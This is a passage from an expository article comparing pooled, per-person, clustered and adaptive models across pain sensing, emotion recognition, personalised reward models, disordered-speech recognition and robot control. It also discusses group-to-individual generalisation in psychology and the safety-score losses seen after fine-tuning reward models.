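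| Share of true levels inside the range | One model for everyone | One model per person | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 1.63 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 2.28 | 2.44 | 1.52 |
| 85% | 2.52 | 2.89 | 1.86 |
| 95% | 3.14 | 3.12 | 2.50 |

Separate models gave wider ranges than the pooled model at every level except 95%, where the two were about equal. Ozek and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data per person, about 99 observations each (8,612 in total). Li and Washington cut each recording into overlapping windows of less than a tenth of a second, which gives roughly 47,000 windows per person. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so they contain far fewer than 47,000 independent pieces of information, but the difference in data between the two studies is still large. That difference is consistent with the crossing point, since separate models should do better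 once each person supplies enough data.

However, the emotion study probably exaggerates the advantage of separate models. Li and Washington trained on the first 70% of each emotional state and tested on the last 15%, so the training and test windows come from the same session. A separate model can succeed by recognising anything that differed between parts of that session, such as a slow change in skin temperature, and the study doesn't show whether it would work on another day.

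The pooled models were also weak. About 53% of the windows were neutral. For six of the 15 people, the pooled model trained on everyone scored between 51% and 55%, about what it would get by always answering "neutral". For six others, it scored 82% or 83%, about what it would get by identifying neutral and stress perfectly but never answering "amused". Li and Washington deliberately used the same settings for all their models instead of tuning the pooled ones. They cite other pooled models that reached 80% and 93% on the same recordings, though with different test sets.

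The pain study has the opposite bias. Ozek and colleagues used a public database whose creators had set the heat levels separately for each participant, which removed some of the differences between people before any model was trained. A cleaner test of the explanation would use one dataset, vary only the amount of data per person, and tune both kinds of model equally well.

### The user who disagreed with everyone else

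One of the eight PersonalLLM users in Dong and colleagues' benchmark agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The user's separate model was right 71% of the time, and Personalized RM was right 57% of the time.

Personalized RM did 3 to 15 points better than the separate model for six of the other seven users. It did 3 points worse for the seventh and 14 points worse for the minority user. Training on the other users' data made the predictions about these two people worse, which is called negative transfer. On average over all eight users, Personalized RM still did about 3 points better.

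Other adaptive methods gave very different results for the same user. GPO reached 81%, the highest accuracy of any method, but only 46% and 49% for two other users, whom the pooled model predicted better. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. Either VPL was not using the person vector or the published table contains a mistake.

The pooled model fails users in the minority because it makes the same prediction for everyone. If seven users prefer the first answer and one prefers the second, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 7/8. The model is right for seven users and wrong for the eighth. More data from the same eight users would only make it more confident.

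An adaptive model can avoid this in principle. The pooled model was wrong about the minority user 65% of the time, so reversing its predictions would have been right 65% of the time. A single negative weight in the person vector could reverse them, yet Personalized RM reached only 57% accuracy.

This may be partly because of how training chooses shared features. Suppose 100 people supply equal amounts of data and the model has space for one more feature. Feature A would reduce the loss by 0.01 for each of 95 people, and feature B would reduce it by 0.1 for each of the other five. The total reduction is 0.95 for A and 0.5 for B, so training favours A, even though B would help each person it affects ten times as much. If each of those five people supplied only a twentieth as much data as each of the others, B's total would fall to 0.025. If nobody in the training data varied along B, the diversity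 condition would fail and the model couldn't learn B at all.

This evidence comes from a single minority user, and that user was a reward model rather than a person. It shows that negative transfer can happen in an adaptive model, but not how often it happens to real people.

### What a builder can do about it

The most direct remedy is to give badly served people more weight in the training loss. In the example, giving each of the five people a weight of 19 would make the two groups count equally. But the model would then depend heavily on the quirks of five people. Estimates from these 100 people would be only as precise as estimates from 19 equally weighted people, by the usual formula for weighted averages, (Σw)²/Σw². The builder also has to know whom to favour. Someone the model predicts badly may have unusual tastes or may just answer inconsistently, and extra weight on inconsistent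 answers adds noise for everyone.

Clustering fits a model to each group of similar people, which avoids weighing one group against another. In the pain study, four clusters of 16 to 27 people gave narrower ranges than either the pooled or the separate models. Ozek and colleagues formed the clusters from each person's average signals at each of the five known pain levels. To be assigned to a cluster in the same way, a new patient would need recordings at all five levels, which are hard to get from someone whose pain is unknown. Clustering also works only if people fall into groups. Kaifosh and Reardon found no obvious groups among 100 wearers of their wristband, and a person who resembles nobody else will be badly served in any cluster.

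For someone like that, the builder can keep a separate model as a fallback and use whichever model better predicts the person's held-back choices. The fallback would have gained Dong and colleagues' minority user 14 points over Personalized RM. But the comparison uses up data. With 20 held-back choices, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 10 points, so only a large difference would show.

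A builder can also recruit more people like those the model serves badly. This adds information instead of redistributing it, and the model can learn features that the original group lacked. Similarly, prototypes from the whole range of chess skill worked better than prototypes from one part of it. Recruiting costs more than the other remedies and works only if such people can be found.

### Speech that the training data left out

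Standard speech recognition systems work badly for many people whose speech is affected by conditions such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). In a large test of recruitment, Google's Project Euphonia collected over a million recordings from more than 1,000 such speakers.

At first, the project concentrated on personal models, which its researchers made by fine-tuning a copy of a typical-speech recogniser for each speaker. *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) mentions personalised models for 432 speakers, with error rates still much higher than the 6% to 8% usual for typical speech. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021), the median speaker had recorded between 1,392 and 1,869 training phrases, depending on how severe the impairment was. Some conditions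 make recording that many phrases exhausting or impossible.

Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added about 1,000 hours of recordings from 1,246 of these speakers to the training data of a large shared model, which also included about 100,000 hours of other speech. They tested on 199 speakers reading phrases, and neither the speakers nor the phrases were in the training data. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. They also varied how often training drew on the new recordings.

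| Sampling weight of the new recordings | Mild impairment | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not used) | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% |

At the best weight, errors fell by about a third in every group, and errors on typical speech stayed the same. On spontaneous speech from 29 people, which is closer to everyday use, errors fell by 26%. The last two rows show that too much weight harmed mainly the people it was supposed to help. At a weight of 10, the model made more errors on speakers with mild impairments than if it had never used the new recordings, probably because it had fitted too closely to the particular speakers and phrases in them.

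#### How far the shared model catches up

Tobin and colleagues say that the new data closed 64% of the gap between the original shared model and personal models. On the recordings used for this comparison, the shared model's error fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, and the personal models' error was 11.3%. But the shared model had 2 billion parameters, while each personal model was a fine-tuned copy of a network with about 140 million. When they trained the smaller network as a shared model on the same recordings, its error fell from 38.2% to 26.4%, closing only 44% of the gap to the personal models. They did not fine-tune the large model for individual speakers. Doing so might have lowered the error below 11.3% and made the remaining gap larger.

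A recent case suggests the gap persists even with very large shared models. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, and his colleague Lobo describe fine-tuning OpenAI's Whisper on a few hundred recordings of Condado's speech. On 100 new phrases, this cut the word error rate from 30% to 12% for the largest version, which OpenAI had trained on about 5 million hours of audio. A medium-sized version went from 49% to 17%, so it did better with his recordings than the largest version did without them. This is only one speaker, but he ran the training on ordinary consumer hardware, which makes personal models more practical than they were for the first Euphonia speakers.

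Recruitment works well here because, as with the wristband's gestures, the right answer is the same for everyone and only the signals differ. Tobin and colleagues didn't even label which recordings came from impaired speakers. Recruiting people who share the minority user's tastes would help a pooled reward model much less, because the model would keep predicting the majority's choice until the newcomers outnumbered everyone else. An adaptive model could benefit sooner, because the extra people would make their distinctive features worth learning.

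### Patterns across people and patterns within one person

Some psychologists have a more basic objection to learning about individuals from groups, which is that a pattern found by comparing people need not hold within any one of them. Peter Molenaar made the case for a science of the individual person in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004).

For example, suppose three typists usually type 40, 60 and 80 words per minute and make 8, 6 and 4 errors per page. Across the three, typing 10 words per minute faster goes with one fewer error per page, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But suppose each typist makes two more errors per page when they type 10 words per minute faster than usual. A model fitted to the three averages would predict that a typist who speeds up will make fewer errors, which would be wrong for all three.

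Patterns across people apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that everyone follows the same process and it does not change over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) argue in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* that human behaviour is unlikely to meet these conditions. Fisher and colleagues used six samples of about 90 people who had each answered the same questions many times. For pairs of variables, they calculated the correlation across people and the correlation over time within each person. They found that the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

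A review, *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, highlights their results on fear and avoidance. Across people, the two were always positively correlated, so more fearful people avoided more. Within individuals, the correlation varied much more. Some people showed none, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt more afraid. *Group-to-individual generalizability and individual-level inferences in cognitive neuroscience* (Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for brain research, where many theories are about processes within one person but much of the evidence comes from group averages.

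This is a strong argument against using a pooled model to explain or advise individuals. It is weaker against adaptive models, which can represent both patterns. For the typists, such a model could be

errors = aᵢ + bᵢ × (speed now − person i's usual speed)

Here aᵢ is the number of errors that person i makes at their usual speed, and bᵢ is the effect of hurrying on that person's errors. If someone makes fewer errors when they hurry, their bᵢ is negative. The pattern across people is the fall in aᵢ as usual speed rises, and the pattern within a person is bᵢ. Both aᵢ and bᵢ can differ between people, and partial pooling can estimate them when each person supplies only a little data.

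The model can't separate aᵢ from bᵢ with only one observation per person, or with many observations if the person always types at the same speed. The shared features must also describe how people vary. If fear depends on different things in different people, a single list of features may be wrong for some of them. And if the process changes over time, a vector fitted in January may no longer describe the person in June.

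### What fitting to individuals does to safety

Fine-tuning a reward model on someone's preferences can make it worse at what it learned before. Dong and colleagues measured this with RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a known better answer. They started with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench and compared its scores before and after fine-tuning. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax".

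Their detailed results don't quite support that description. The largest losses came from P-SOUPS.

| RewardBench category | Before fine-tuning | Separate models | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 84% | 77% | 58% |
| Ordinary chat | 96% | 76% | 65% |

The separate models lost 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. The pooled model lost more in all three categories, although it isn't personalised. Separate models fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries lost nothing. The losses therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on the P-SOUPS data, whose labels concern expertise, informativeness and style, rather than from fitting individuals.

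The losses are still a practical problem for personalisation, because a builder with 500 separate models has to check each one. Freezing the shared part of an adaptive model protects the features it has learned, but a person vector can still give a negative weight to a feature that matters for safety. RewardBench tests only how a reward model ranks answers, so these results don't show how much less safe a chatbot trained with that model would be.

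### Sharing after the reward models are finished

A reward model only scores behaviour, and a system still has to learn behaviour that scores well. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows that sharing can help at this later stage even when every user has a separate, accurate reward model. The tests used two simulated robots, one that runs on two legs and one that hops, and scripted users who each wanted a certain speed and, in some tests, also a certain energy use or height.

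The usual method starts each user's robot with the same untrained controller and improves it by trial and error, using that user's reward model. This never worked for some users. With the running robot and a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when Kim and Choi increased training from 400,000 steps to 3.2 million. The reward model ranked behaviours correctly, but the untrained controller was so far from the target that small improvements were hard to find.

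Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses controllers trained for some users as starting points for training other users' controllers. It keeps every controller it has trained and scores each one with every user's reward model. It sets aside users for whom no controller yet does reasonably well. From the rest, it picks the worst-served user, takes the controller that suits that user best, and trains it further on that user's reward. A penalty keeps the new controller from changing too much at once. Each user finally gets the stored controller that their own reward model scores highest.

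CurriPO's average user satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method, depending on the robot and the users' preferences. The gain was largest for users whom the usual method had served badly. With 12 users who cared only about the running robot's speed, the worst-served user's satisfaction was 0.35 with CurriPO and at most 0.09 with any other method. CurriPO gave the worst-served user the best result in 15 of 16 settings. It was also much faster, because it doesn't train a controller from scratch for every user. Its training took 1.1 hours for 12 users and 1.6 hours for 100, while the other methods needed 22 to 48 hours for 100 users.

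For the target speed of 5, CurriPO reached a satisfaction of 0.45 when it trained on users in the order it chose, compared with 0.13 when it trained on the same users in random order. The chosen order moves from user to user in small steps, which are easy to find among scripted users who differ in only one or two numbers. A real person with an isolated preference may have no similar users to provide those steps, and Kim and Choi have not yet tested the method on real people or on language models.
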